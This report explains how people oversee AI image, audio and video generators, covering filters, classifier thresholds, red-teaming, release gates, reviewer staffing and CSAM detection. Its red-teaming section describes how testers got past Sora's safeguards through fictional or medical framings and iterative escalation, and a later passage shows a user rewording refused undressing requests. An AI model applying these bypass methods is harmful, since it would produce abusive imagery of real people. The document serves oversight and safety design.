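# Human oversight and accountability in AI image, audio and video generators

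## What does it mean to oversee an image, audio or video generator?

An image, audio or video generator is an AI model, together with the product built around it, that makes or alters pictures, sound or video. A user types a description, or uploads a photograph and asks for a change, and gets back a new file. The results are called synthetic media. Most synthetic media is harmless, but some of it is a nude picture of a real person who never agreed to one, or a copy of someone's voice asking a relative for money. Companies that run generators rely mostly on automated filters to stop such material. Human oversight is the work people do alongside those filters, checking some of what goes in and comes out and stepping in when something goes wrong.

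The developer builds the generator. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) explains that what engineers would call a developer is a "provider" in EU law. The deployer offers the generator to users, sometimes inside another company's app. The user makes the request. A platform, such as a social network or a messaging service, carries the finished file to other people. Any of these companies may pay reviewers to look at prompts, outputs or complaints. The depicted person is the one whose face, body or voice appears in the result, and they may never have heard of the product.

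One company can hold several of these roles. OpenAI builds the GPT-Image models and offers them in ChatGPT, so there it is both developer and deployer. It also sells access to the models through an API, which lets other firms' software send requests to them. In that case, the other firm is the deployer. In its *CSAM guidance* (child sexual abuse material), OpenAI tells these firms that they are responsible for their users' compliance with the law. It calls them "developers", meaning software developers rather than developers of the model.

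### The path of a request

Suppose a man uploads a photograph of a colleague to an image generator and asks for the same picture with her in underwear. What happens to his request depends on choices the developer made long before he typed it.

The developer first gathers training data, the images and captions from which the model learns. People choose the sources, write the filtering rules and can look through samples. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards, mentions filters that reduce personal information in this data and classifiers that help keep out explicit material. Once there is a working model, people can try to make it produce bad outputs, and they can refuse to release it.

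After release, the man's request goes through a prompt check. In Images 2.5, a language model compares the request with OpenAI's policy and refuses it if it breaks the rules. A separate monitoring model examines the text and the uploaded photograph together, which matters here because the photograph alone is innocent. For child abuse material, companies also use an older tool, hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with a list of known files. OpenAI combines it with a classifier meant to find new material in uploads, and its Child Safety Team reports the material found. Runway, a developer of video generators, describes a similar arrangement in *Our Approach to Child Safety*, with permanent bans and, where appropriate, reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States. A company could also hold doubtful requests at this point until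 a reviewer had read them, though users would have to wait.

If the request gets through, generation begins. Nobody normally watches this step, but training can shape it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) says the company trained the "thinking" version of that earlier model to respond to a bad request with a safe picture, which might, for example, show the colleague in a winter coat.

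The next step is the output check, in which the monitoring model examines the finished image and can block it before display. Filters have more to examine in a video. OpenAI's September 2025 system card for Sora 2, a video generator, lists output frames, audio transcripts, scene descriptions and users' comments. The output check is the last point at which a reviewer could keep the picture from the man who asked for it. Once the product displays the picture, he can save a copy, which no later decision by the company will affect.

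Developers attach marks of origin to help people recognise synthetic media once a user shares it. OpenAI uses both C2PA metadata, a signed record that travels with the file, and SynthID, an invisible watermark in the image itself. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a screenshot or a platform's re-encoding can strip the metadata. The platform's moderators can still take the image down, usually after somebody complains. A complaint is often the depicted person's first chance to affect anything, and the reviewer who reads it can also suspend the account or pass the case to whoever maintains the filters.

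OpenAI's card for Images 2.5 covers most of this path in some detail, but it describes no complaint step and mentions human reviewers only in the monitoring of biological misuse. It describes no point at which a person would necessarily see the colleague's picture. OpenAI does employ reviewers elsewhere, such as on its Child Safety Team, and it has since listed a card for Images 2.6 on its *Deployment safety* page.

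All this assumes a hosted generator, one that runs on the company's own computers. Some developers publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone with suitable hardware can run it at home. Wu and colleagues cite Alibaba's Qwen-Image 2.1 as a model that people can run outside the developer's moderation. The developer's best opportunities to oversee such a model come before release, and much of the remaining oversight falls to platforms and the law.

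### Oversight and accountability

Oversight is the power to see what a system does and to change it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as deliberate monitoring and intervening, which means an organisation has to give particular people the job and train them for it. An overseer must understand enough to recognise trouble and have enough control to do something about it. The University of York adds that overseers need time, because a person can't override a decision that has taken effect before she has understood it.

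The online course Ethics of AI, in *What is accountability?*, describes accountability as being answerable for a system, its behaviour and its potential impacts. In practice, someone has to explain what happened and bear the consequences, and that person doesn't have to be the one who was monitoring the system.

Oversight and accountability can fall to different people. For example, a photo app might rent its generator from another company. A contractor who reviews each flagged picture and can block it has oversight, but if she approves a picture she should have blocked, neither she nor her employer will have to explain why. The app's product director is accountable, because the director signed a statement that the feature is safe and will have to explain the failure to a regulator. But the director lacks oversight, having never seen the queue, and only the company that owns the generator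 can change its filters or switch it off.

Gaube and colleagues consider the director's position the more dangerous kind of failure, because giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm creates an illusion of control. *Humanwashing* (2026) discusses a complaint from the opposite direction, that oversight policies let organisations adopt flawed algorithms and then "shirk accountability for any harms that result". Both problems can occur together, since a company can point to its reviewers as proof that someone is in charge while giving them neither the authority to change anything nor a superior who answers for the result.

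### In the loop, on the loop, in command

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each item before the system acts on it. With a human on the loop, a person watches the system's behaviour over time and can step in, but doesn't approve each item. Writers use both phrases loosely. To distinguish them, Baum and Laux describe the person in the loop as a gate and the person on the loop as a switch. If pictures stop going out when the reviewer is away, she is in the loop; if they continue, she is on it. A compulsory sign-off therefore puts her in the loop even if she approves everything by habit, while a thirty-second window for a veto puts her on the loop, because the picture goes out if she does nothing.

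What a person on the loop can do depends on when they see the outputs. Someone who watches them live may stop the colleague's picture, while someone who reads the logs every Friday is too late to stop it but can adjust the filters for next week's requests. Baum and Laux also count a person who sets the limits in advance, provided she can inspect the results and revise those limits while the system is in use. Their example is a self-driving car's emergency brake. No passenger can correct it in the moment, but someone can set its sensitivity beforehand.

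Human in command is a broader idea. The European Union's expert group on AI described it in its 2019 guidelines, quoted in *Human Agency and Oversight*, as the ability to oversee the system's whole activity, including its social and legal effects, and to decide when and how to use it, or whether to use it at all. At a company that makes a generator, the person in command is whoever can decide, for example, that the product will not edit photographs of real people.

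The same guidelines acknowledge that human intervention in every decision cycle is often "neither possible nor desirable". It is impossible as a general rule for a popular image generator. OpenAI claims more than 3 billion images a week, though The Next Web notes that nobody has independently audited the figure. Designers therefore combine forms of oversight. *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (Jerry, Moreno and Martínez, 2026) proposes one combination for AI-written medication instructions. Automated checks release most items and send the risky or uncertain ones to a reviewer, who must approve them before release. This is escalation, which means passing a case to someone with more authority or expertise under a stated rule. Supervisors on the loop then track the number of alerts and the share of escalated items, and adjust the checks when either drifts. The paper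 presents the mechanism as transferable to other fields but reports no user study, so its performance is unknown. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) stresses that a reviewer's presence does not make oversight reliable.

### Classifiers, thresholds, recall and precision

In a mixed design, people see mainly what the automated checks send them. The usual check is a safety classifier, a model that scores a prompt or an output for breach of policy and can block it. OpenAI offers other companies a free one, described in *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). It takes text or images and returns a score and a yes or no for each category of harm, plus an overall yes or no. It checks images for sexual content, violence and self-harm, but its categories for hate, harassment and sexual content involving minors work on text only. For abuse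 material in images, OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* points companies to other tools, including a Google classifier whose output sets the order in which reviewers look at files.

Some classifiers learn from labelled examples, while others are language models that apply a written policy to each case, so a company can change the rule by editing the text. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is of the second kind. In its technical report on the model, OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, and that reasoning through a policy takes more time and computing power.

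A score blocks nothing until someone picks a threshold, the value above which the system acts. Imagine 1,000 images, of which 20 violate the policy, and a classifier that scores each from 0 to 1. At a threshold of 0.5 it flags 40 images, and 16 of those really are violations. Recall is the share of violating items that it catches, 16 out of 20, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged items that really violate the policy, 16 out of 40, or 40%. Four bad images get through and 24 harmless ones get stuck. Moving the threshold changes both numbers:

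| Threshold | Images flagged | Violations among them | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12 | 11 | 55% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 16 | 80% | 40% |
| 0.2 | 100 | 19 | 95% | 19% |

Raising the threshold tends to cut false alarms but let more violations through, and lowering it does the reverse, as Google explains in its guide to these measures. The right setting depends on how serious the harm is. At 0.2, the filter misses one violation and stops 81 harmless pictures, which may be tolerable when the harm is grave but absurd when it is a rude joke. Whoever sets the threshold decides which mistakes users and depicted people will have to live with and, if flagged images go to reviewers, how much work the reviewers get.

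Accuracy, the share of all images that the classifier sorts correctly, is a poor measure here. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier sorts 972 of the 1,000 images correctly, but a filter that flagged nothing would sort 980 correctly and catch no violations.

Precision also depends on how rare violations are. If the same 20 violations were among 10,000 images, the same classifier at the same threshold would still catch about 16, but it would also flag about 244 harmless images. Precision would fall to about 6%, and a reviewer would look at roughly fifteen harmless images for each one that broke the rules.

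A generator usually has more than one filter, so a developer may report recall for all the filters together. In its tests of Images 2.0, OpenAI counted a violating image as caught if either the prompt check or the image check would have stopped it. If the prompt check catches 12 of the 20 images and the image check catches 14, with 10 caught by both, the two together catch 16.

### How media differ from text

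Much of this would apply equally to a chatbot, but one difference is who gets hurt. A person who receives bad advice from a chatbot is usually the one who asked for it, and he can at least see the answer and report it. The colleague in the photograph has no account or report button, and she may learn of the picture only when somebody sends it to her. The user who generated it does see it, but is very unlikely to report it. The picture can also persuade people in a way that a written claim about her would not, because, as Wu and colleagues observe, viewers associate photographs with a camera that was present.

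Live audio lacks the pause between generation and delivery that the other safeguards depend on. An image generator can check a finished picture before displaying it, but a voice generated during a phone call reaches the listener as the model produces it, so a reviewer has no finished file to approve. A person can end the call, but only after the listener has heard the words that prompted her to do so. That leaves people to decide in advance whose voices the system may imitate and what should cut it off automatically, which is close to Baum and Laux's emergency brake.

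Video allows that pause, but reviewing it is slow. A reviewer can glance over a page of thumbnails in a few seconds, whereas 1,000 ten-second clips take nearly three hours to watch once at normal speed. Checking a few frames from each clip is quicker but can miss whatever happens between them. The sound needs its own check, and a transcript isn't enough because it records only the words. It wouldn't show that a clip used a real person's voice to speak a stranger's sentence.

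## What should people check before a generator is released?

Before a generator is released, no users are waiting for its output, so a tester can spend an afternoon on one prompt and a manager can delay the launch by a month. Developers can use this time to have people check the training data, attack the model, assess its most dangerous outputs and decide whether to release it. They can then admit users in stages and repeat some of the checks whenever the product changes. How much these checks achieve depends on what the reviewers can see, what they have the power to decide, and whether they leave a record that others can use.

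### Training data

In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in LAION-5B, an open dataset that developers had used to train image generators. Thorn's *Protect your AI model from misuse* (2025), a guide from a child-protection charity that also sells detection software, puts the number of images in the thousands. LAION-5B has more than five billion entries, so a person looking at one per second, day and night, would need over 150 years to view them all.

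Thorn now advises developers to run hash matching and a classifier on their training data, as companies do on uploads. Files flagged by either tool go to a reviewer, who decides whether they are abuse material. The company then removes the harmful files and reports verified material to a reporting agency. The reviewer sees only the flagged files, so she can't vouch for the rest of the dataset.

Thorn also tells developers to keep pictures of children separate from adult sexual material. A generator can combine things it learned from different pictures, so one trained on both might produce abuse imagery even if its training data contained none. A reviewer checking files one at a time would miss this risk, because each file may be legal. Someone has to decide what the dataset as a whole should contain, for example by excluding all pornography.

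The record at this stage lists what went into the dataset and what the company took out. It becomes important if somebody finds abuse material in the dataset after training, because deleting a file doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it, and the developer will need to know which models to withdraw or retrain. OpenAI's card for Images 2.5 gives no figures for what its data filters removed or how much of it a person checked.

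### Adversarial testing

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a model break its rules. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) describes how this worked for the company's first video generator. Between September and December 2024, testers in nine countries examined more than 15,000 generations while OpenAI was still changing the safeguards. They found that a medical, science-fiction or fantasy setting weakened the protection against sexual content until OpenAI added more safeguards. Testers also reached material that no single prompt would produce by making many attempts, picking the most worrying result and feeding it back into Sora as the starting point for something worse.

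A fixed list of prompts would probably have missed this, because the tester has to look at a result and imagine what it could become. In such an arrangement, testers advise the company, which decides what to fix and when to launch. OpenAI used the testers' findings to adjust its prompt filters, blocklists and classifier thresholds.

Developers can also reuse the testers' prompts. For OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the company turned thousands of red-team prompts into an automated test. It ran them through a version of the model built to comply with requests, then measured the share of unsafe video that its filters blocked. The share ranged from 95.1% for violence and gore to 99.7% for self-harm. A company can repeat such a test after every change, but it covers only tricks that somebody has already thought of.

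In its system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5, OpenAI reports only automated tests for content policy violations, with software also judging whether each picture broke the rules. Neither card mentions human red teamers. They may have taken part, but readers can't tell whether anyone tried the patient approach that worked on Sora.

### Testing for abuse material

Red teamers can only find out whether a generator will produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM) by trying to make it do so, and if they succeed, they may have committed a crime. UK law forbids making or possessing CSAM even when it is synthetic. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025), written by a Home Office minister, said that the law either blocked companies from such testing or exposed them to significant legal risk. As a result, developers couldn't identify when their safeguards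 failed or verify that a repair had worked.

A developer can still test some of the parts separately. For the first Sora, OpenAI measured how well a classifier recognised children, using nearly 5,000 pictures of realistic and fictitious adults and children. The classifier recognised 1,555 of the 1,589 realistic children, or 97.9%. This kind of test doesn't require abuse images, and the developer can test its filter for sexual content in the same way. But neither test would show what the generator produces when somebody gets past the filters.

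The UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026 allows ministers to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to specified offences they may commit while testing. The scheme also covers extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), ministers will be able to authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which collects reports of abuse images online. The Independent's *Law change set to allow AI testing* (2025) adds that the government planned to bring in experts to help prevent leaks of illegal material. The same article quotes the children's charity NSPCC, which wanted the law to make testing compulsory, whereas the scheme as the government has described it only permits testing.

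The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but developers can't rely on its new testing defence until ministers make regulations. A government factsheet from May, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), describes the defence as a delegated power, meaning that a minister has to act before it applies. A law firm's briefing from July, DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), notes that only certain provisions of the Act had come into force. It is unclear whether ministers have made the testing regulations since.

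### Expert assessment

Most testers can recognise a nude picture, but few could tell whether a diagram of a laboratory procedure would work. To test Images 2.0, OpenAI wrote prompts meant to produce infographics and other pictures that could help a novice make biotoxins or other dangerous substances, then asked a bioweapons expert to judge the results. In a limited number of cases, the expert found the pictures accurate enough that they might help.

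In response, OpenAI chose safeguards as if the model had high capability in biology, a level defined in its Preparedness Framework for severe risks. It wrote an image version of its biological safety policy and had its monitoring model apply that policy to every input and output.

In this case, one expert's judgement changed how OpenAI protected an entire product, but OpenAI doesn't say how many images the expert examined, how many were worrying or what standard the expert applied. It also doesn't mention a second expert who might have disagreed. OpenAI tested the resulting filter on 772 images, but reports only that recall and precision were comparable with those of its text filters.

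OpenAI says it tested Images 2.5 differently, using existing tests of biological and cyber capability for language models. It told the image model to draw its working and final answer in a picture, and graded only the final answer as it appeared there. Neither Images 2.5 model reached the company's threshold for high capability in either field, but OpenAI kept the biological safeguards as a precaution.

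The newer method is easier to repeat, and its results are easier to compare across models. But it tests whether the model can answer a question, whereas the expert was judging whether a picture would help a beginner. A model that answers questions badly might still draw one useful diagram. Developers should probably use both methods, and ask the expert to write down why a picture is or isn't dangerous so someone else can check the reasoning.

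### The release decision

The person who decides on release should have the test results, the experts' findings and a list of unfixed problems. That person can approve, limit, postpone or refuse the release.

Pre-release test results will often be mixed. In OpenAI's tests, one of the Images 2.5 models let through fewer violating pictures overall than Images 2.0, but slightly more in the wrongdoing category (2.86% of prompts, compared with 2.45%). Those percentages are consistent with seven pictures and six pictures out of 245. OpenAI describes such regressions as statistically insignificant, which is reasonable. Still, readers would have more confidence in the decision to release the model if OpenAI had said beforehand how large a rise it would accept. Its system cards for Images 2.0, Images 2.5 and Sora 2 give no pass mark for these tests.

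European Union law will soon set a minimum. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) reports that two new bans apply from 2 December 2026. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), one ban covers systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. The other covers systems that generate or alter child sexual abuse material.

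A developer can't put a system on the market if its intended purpose is to produce such material. The bans also apply to a general-purpose generator if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards". Those safeguards must reliably prevent the material, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and correct misuse that people observe or report.

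A recital, which explains how to read the articles, treats preventive measures as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material. A developer will have trouble demonstrating this without test records. The recital gives no figure for a sufficient reduction. Its examples of safeguards include data cleaning, refusal training, filters and ways to report abuse, but it doesn't list human review.

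Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) notes that deployers break the bans only if they use a system for the purpose of making the banned material. Prevention therefore falls mostly to developers. The CSAM ban allows red teaming only where national law provides a defence, so it doesn't solve the testers' legal problem.

A developer's own rules may need to go further than the bans. The recital excludes from the ban realistic, partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexually explicit activity. If a man asks for a picture of his colleague in underwear, the result could be excluded too. A developer that wants to prevent such edits has to make that a release criterion.

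### Staged access

A company can also approve a limited release first. OpenAI opened Sora 2 by invitation in September 2025. It restricted all video uploads and any image uploads of photorealistic people, and it set strict moderation thresholds for content involving minors.

A limited trial with early users lets staff see what people ask for when nobody has told them to attack the system. Staff can then widen access, keep the limits or end the trial. Before launching the first Sora, OpenAI studied more than 500,000 requests from over 300 early users. It learned, among other things, that visible watermarks got in artists' way, and it let paying users download videos without them, though it kept the C2PA metadata. The artists could explain why the watermarks bothered them, but people who might appear in a video or mistake it for a real one had no similar part in the trial.

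Invitations limit who can make a video, but anyone could end up watching it or appearing in it. The Sora app had a social feed and allowed downloads, and Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) reports that it went viral after its launch. Limits on uploads probably protect the people depicted better than invitations do, since they apply to every invited user.

A useful record of a staged release would include the conditions for moving to the next stage. The Sora 2 system card includes none. OpenAI wrote that it would learn from how people used the product and that specific safeguards might change. OpenAI could therefore relax a limit because the trial had gone well or just because users wanted more.

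OpenAI has since closed Sora, a decision it announced in March 2026. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 26 April as the end of the app and website and 24 September as the planned end of the API. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) links the decision to the computing power Sora used when AI companies were short of it. The closure is therefore weak evidence about whether the staged release protected anyone.

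### When the product changes

An approval covers the version of a product that people tested, but developers keep changing their products. In the UK, the Online Safety Act requires the services it regulates to assess the risk of illegal content, and to update that assessment before making any significant change (Mondaq, 2026). In January 2026, the regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X over its Grok chatbot, partly to determine whether X failed to assess the risk before it introduced or modified the feature.

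This duty doesn't apply to every generator. The Act regulates search services and services where users share material with one another. It generally doesn't cover a standalone chatbot if users can't share its pictures there and it doesn't search several websites or produce pornography. According to Mondaq's *Online Safety Reforms To Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks* (2026), the government announced in February that it would close this gap for AI chatbots by amending the Crime and Policing Bill.

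Even a new mode on an existing model can be a significant change, and testing only the standard mode can miss its effects. Images 2.0 has a thinking mode that can search the web and make several pictures from one prompt, and OpenAI tested it separately. The thinking mode produced pictures that violated policy less often than the standard mode did, but the filters caught a smaller share of them.

### A model release gate

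A company that wants to let users edit photographs of people could set up a release gate. It would write down conditions before testing begins and release the feature only once it meets them.

| Condition | Evidence | If the feature falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers have ruled on every flagged training file, and each data source has documentation | Dataset record | Remove the source and retrain if necessary |
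| In 3,000 attempts to undress a clothed adult, no violating picture reaches the user | Test log with prompts and outputs | Refuse release |
| No category of harm is more than half a percentage point worse than in the current version | Results by category | Repair and test again |
| After two weeks, human testers know of no working way round the filters | Testers' report | Repair and let the testers try again |
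| For the first month, only 5,000 invited adults have access, and reviewers read every complaint from a depicted person | Complaint log | Keep the limit or withdraw the feature |

Filters can still fail in use after a clean result on the second condition. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This is about 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so 3,000 attempts without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of about one in 1,000. At that rate, if users made 100,000 similar attempts, about 100 could get past the filters. Someone has to decide whether that is acceptable, and might reasonably conclude that the company shouldn't offer the feature.

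The person who decides whether a generator can be released shouldn't have a bonus that depends on the launch, and her refusal should stand unless a named superior overrules it in writing. She also needs the results of the checks before the company announces a date, because refusing becomes much harder afterwards. A refusal may delay the launch by a few weeks. If the company instead has to withdraw a feature soon after launch, as some have, users will already have saved the pictures they made with it.

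The reviewer's approval should lapse when the company changes the model, a filter threshold, the kinds of upload it accepts or the people who can use the feature. It should also lapse after a serious incident, and after six months in any case, because users keep finding new ways round filters. Rerunning the automated tests may be enough for a small change. But if the company adds a button that posts the edited photograph publicly, the reviewer should review the whole feature again, even though the model is the same.

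## Which requests and outputs should reach a human reviewer?

Once a generator is public, reviewers have to keep up with what its users generate. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) gives a weekly total of more than 3 billion images for ChatGPT and the API together, or about 5,000 a second.

Suppose a reviewer needs 10 seconds to judge an image and has 30 productive hours a week after breaks, training and meetings. Both figures are assumptions. She can then review 30 × 3,600 ÷ 10 = 10,800 images a week, and the number of reviewers OpenAI would need depends on how many images it wants a person to see:

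| Share of images reviewed | Images a week | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3 billion | about 278,000 |
| 1% | 30 million | about 2,800 |
| 0.1% | 3 million | about 280 |
| 0.01% | 300,000 | about 28 |

These numbers are probably too low. Ten seconds is long enough to recognise a nude picture, but the reviewer may also have to read the prompt, compare the result with the uploaded photograph and work out whether the person in it is real. If the average case took a minute, reviewing 1% would take about 16,700 people. The 3 billion also leaves out uploads and refused requests, some of which deserve review more than most finished pictures do.

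Even with 280 reviewers, the developer would check only one in every 1,000 images before they go out, so it needs a good way to choose which images to review.

### What the filters leave for people

Automated filters make the first selection. OpenAI's system can stop a request at three points, each of which leaves different evidence for later review. A refusal before generation leaves a prompt but no picture. An input block leaves the prompt and any photograph the user uploaded, and an output block leaves a finished picture that the user never saw.

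In all three cases the user gets nothing, so a reviewer doesn't need to hurry to protect the depicted person from the result. But the case may still matter. If the upload was CSAM, the user may have committed a crime whatever the generator did with it. A user who has just had five requests refused may also well try again.

Violating pictures do damage when the filters fail to stop them. When OpenAI tested Images 2.5 with prompts written to produce violations, between 1% and 1.5% of the prompts produced a violating picture that the filters would have let through. A reviewer who sees only flagged images will never see these, so the company has to find them another way, such as through complaints, users' histories or random samples.

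OpenAI describes another layer that reviews whole conversations afterward. To find biological misuse, reasoning models with advanced knowledge of biology search for suspicious activity, using signals from the image monitor, and human reviewers help enforce the policy. This can catch misuse that a check on single images would miss, such as when a user asks over a conversation for six laboratory diagrams that are each ordinary but together explain how to make something dangerous.

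### Choosing the cases

Severity is the first thing to consider when deciding what a human should review. If one image has a 30% chance of being CSAM and another has a 90% chance of being a mildly offensive caricature, a queue sorted by score alone would put the caricature first. A company can avoid this by giving each category of harm its own threshold and queue.

A month before the Sora app closed, OpenAI wrote in *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) that automated systems scanned everything in the feed and that human review "focused on the highest-impact harms". This is a sensible use of scarce reviewers, but OpenAI didn't define those harms. Readers can't tell whether a sexual video of an adult who hadn't consented would have counted, or whether a reviewer would have seen it before users did.

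Reviewers can also take the cases where the classifier's score is least conclusive. In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 images violate the policy. Suppose the company automatically blocks the 12 images that score above 0.9, releases the 900 that score below 0.2, and sends the other 88, which include eight violations, to a reviewer. If she judges all 88 correctly, the company blocks 19 of the 20 violations and only one harmless image. With the classifier alone, it would have to block 81 harmless images to catch the same 19 violations.

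But she has to look at nearly 9% of all the images. At OpenAI's volume, that would take about 24,000 reviewers. If she reviewed only the 28 images between 0.5 and 0.9, and the company released everything below 0.5, it would take about 7,800 reviewers, but the system would miss four violations instead of one. Real traffic probably contains a smaller share of doubtful images than this example, but a company running a popular generator would still have to keep the review band narrow or use it for only a few categories.

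In its child-safety guidance for other companies, OpenAI recommends human review of "high-confidence or high-severity signals". A high classifier score is a good enough reason to block a picture. But if the picture appears to be child sexual abuse material, the company may also report the user to the authorities, and someone should look at it before the company accuses anybody of a crime.

Complaints alert reviewers to pictures that the filters missed. OpenAI advises companies to give users a visible way to report a problem, and to send the report to a monitored queue with enough information for someone to decide what to do. It also suggests a network of trusted expert reporters, such as the Internet Watch Foundation and other hotlines. A company could reasonably review their reports before those from anonymous users, since some users will report anything they dislike.

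Sora users could report any video, comment, profile, direct message or character. That wouldn't have helped someone without an account, like the colleague whose photograph a man uploaded. She needs a form that anyone can open, and the company has to accept her complaint even if she has only the picture. OpenAI kept internal tools for Sora that could search by image or sound and trace a video back to the app. With a similar tool, a reviewer can start from the file the colleague received, find the request that produced it, and check whether the same user has made others.

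A user's history can change how a reviewer reads a picture. Suppose a man asks a generator twelve times to undress a colleague in a photograph, rewording the request after each refusal, then asks for a "swimwear catalogue" and gets a picture. The thirteenth request looks harmless on its own. If a rule sent an account to a reviewer after, say, five refusals involving the same photograph, the reviewer would see all thirteen requests together.

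This is harder when the man uses another company's app, because the generator's developer may see only that the requests come from that company. OpenAI asks such companies to attach a stable identifier to each user's requests, and to hash any email address or username first, which turns it into a code that doesn't reveal the person's identity. OpenAI can then see that one user made all thirteen attempts and tell the app's owner. The identifier also makes it less likely that one person's misuse will disrupt access for the app's other users.

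Unlike all these rules, a random sample doesn't depend on a filter, a complaint or a pattern to arouse suspicion. If one image in 10,000 violates the policy, a reviewer who checks 18,000 random images can expect to find about two violations. This catches few offenders, but one of the two violations might be of a kind nobody had thought to write a filter for. The sample also helps the company estimate how common violations are.

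### Dividing the reviewers' time

Consider a smaller developer whose users make 10 million images a week. It has 20 reviewers, with 600 productive hours between them. It might divide their week like this, though all the figures are invented:

| Reason for review | Cases a week | Time per case | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible CSAM or other grave harm | 6,000 | 1 minute | 100 |
| Complaints | 3,000 | 4 minutes | 200 |
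| Accounts with repeated refusals | 600 | 10 minutes | 100 |
| Uncertain scores | 54,000 | 10 seconds | 150 |
| Random sample | 18,000 | 10 seconds | 50 |

Complaints make up less than 4% of the cases but take a third of the reviewers' time. If they double after the launch of a new feature, the company has to find another 200 hours. It should decide beforehand where those hours will come from, because otherwise the reviewers will probably hurry. The best source is the time spent reviewing images with uncertain scores. The company can set the filter to block all of those images for a while, which will annoy some users but needs no reviewers. It should keep reviewing the random sample, even though nobody outside the company would notice if it stopped, because it most needs to learn what its filters are missing when a feature is new.

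The first reviewer won't always be the right person to decide. OpenAI advises companies to write a response playbook that defines who reviews reports, how to escalate urgent cases inside and outside the company, what action to take against users, and who can make those decisions. If a reviewer realises from a conversation that a child is in immediate danger, for example, OpenAI advises referring the case to the emergency services. The reviewer needs to know in advance whether she may call them herself or has to find a manager first, especially if she works at night.

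### Review before or after display

A person can review a picture before or after the user sees it. Reviewing it beforehand delays the picture, which matters to companies that compete on speed. OpenAI, for example, advertises that Images 2.5 generates an image in up to 50% less time than its predecessor. If the company held 1% of its images for a ten-second review, about 50 images would need review every second, and about 500 reviewers would have to be on duty at all times. Users whose images were held would wait a little over ten seconds if a reviewer were always free.

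But demand isn't steady. If the number of held images doubled for two hours with no added reviewers, about 360,000 images would pile up. The last user to join the queue would wait two hours for a picture that is most likely harmless.

In return, the company gets a chance to prevent the harm completely, because the man never receives a picture that the reviewer rejects. If she sees it an hour after he does, he may already have sent it to the whole office, and she can then protect only the next person.

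A company could also show the user a draft and hold only its publication for review. On Sora, for example, a video went to the feed only if its maker chose to share it. Holding publication would work fairly well for a fake news clip, which does most of its harm by reaching a large audience. It would protect the colleague much less, because the man would already have what he wanted and could send it privately.

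For most doubtful requests, an automatic refusal costs less than human review and protects the depicted person just as well. Holding a picture for review makes sense when the harm would be grave but some people have a good reason to ask. For example, a charity might want an illustration showing women how to check their breasts for lumps. A filter could easily mistake the request for pornography, and the charity would probably rather wait an hour than be refused.

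### OpenAI's CSAM classifier

A better classifier can change how many reviewers a company needs. In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier for child sexual abuse material, announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. The company developed it with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American organisation that receives reports of such material. According to Business Standard, the classifier examines an image's visible content, so it can flag abuse that is missing from the databases used for hash matching. A separate signal marks images that may be AI-generated. Each image gets a risk score, which reviewers use to decide what to look at first.

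Business Standard reports that in OpenAI's early evaluations, the classifier cut the number of images that needed review by 48% while finding about as many abusive images as the company's existing system, so the images it flagged were about twice as likely to contain abuse. El Observador, a Uruguayan newspaper, reports that in tests on images from real use, reviewers confirmed 72% of the alerts as previously unknown CSAM.

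The first two results describe the same change. If the old system flags 100 images and 37 of them are abusive, its precision is 37%. The new one flags 52 images and finds the same 37, so its precision is 71%. As long as the number of abusive images found stays the same, precision rises by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.52, or about 1.9.

Outlets disagree about what fell by 48%. The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026), Business Standard and El Observador say it was the total number of flagged images. UA.News' *OpenAI unveils tool to detect child sexual abuse material*, which relays a report from The Hill, says it was false flags.

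The figures fit a 48% drop in total flags better than The Hill's reading, a 48% drop in false flags. Suppose the new classifier flags 52 images, 37 of them abusive and 15 harmless. Under The Hill's reading, the old system would have had about 29 false flags, and its precision would have been 37 out of 66, or 56%. The new classifier's flags would then be only about 1.3 times as likely to contain abuse, rather than twice. In general, if the new precision is *p*, the improvement under this reading is *p* + (1 − *p*) ÷ 0.52. That comes close to 2 only when *p* is close to zero, meaning that nearly everything the new classifier flags is harmless. A confirmation rate of 72% is hard to reconcile with that, even if it comes from a different test from the other figures.

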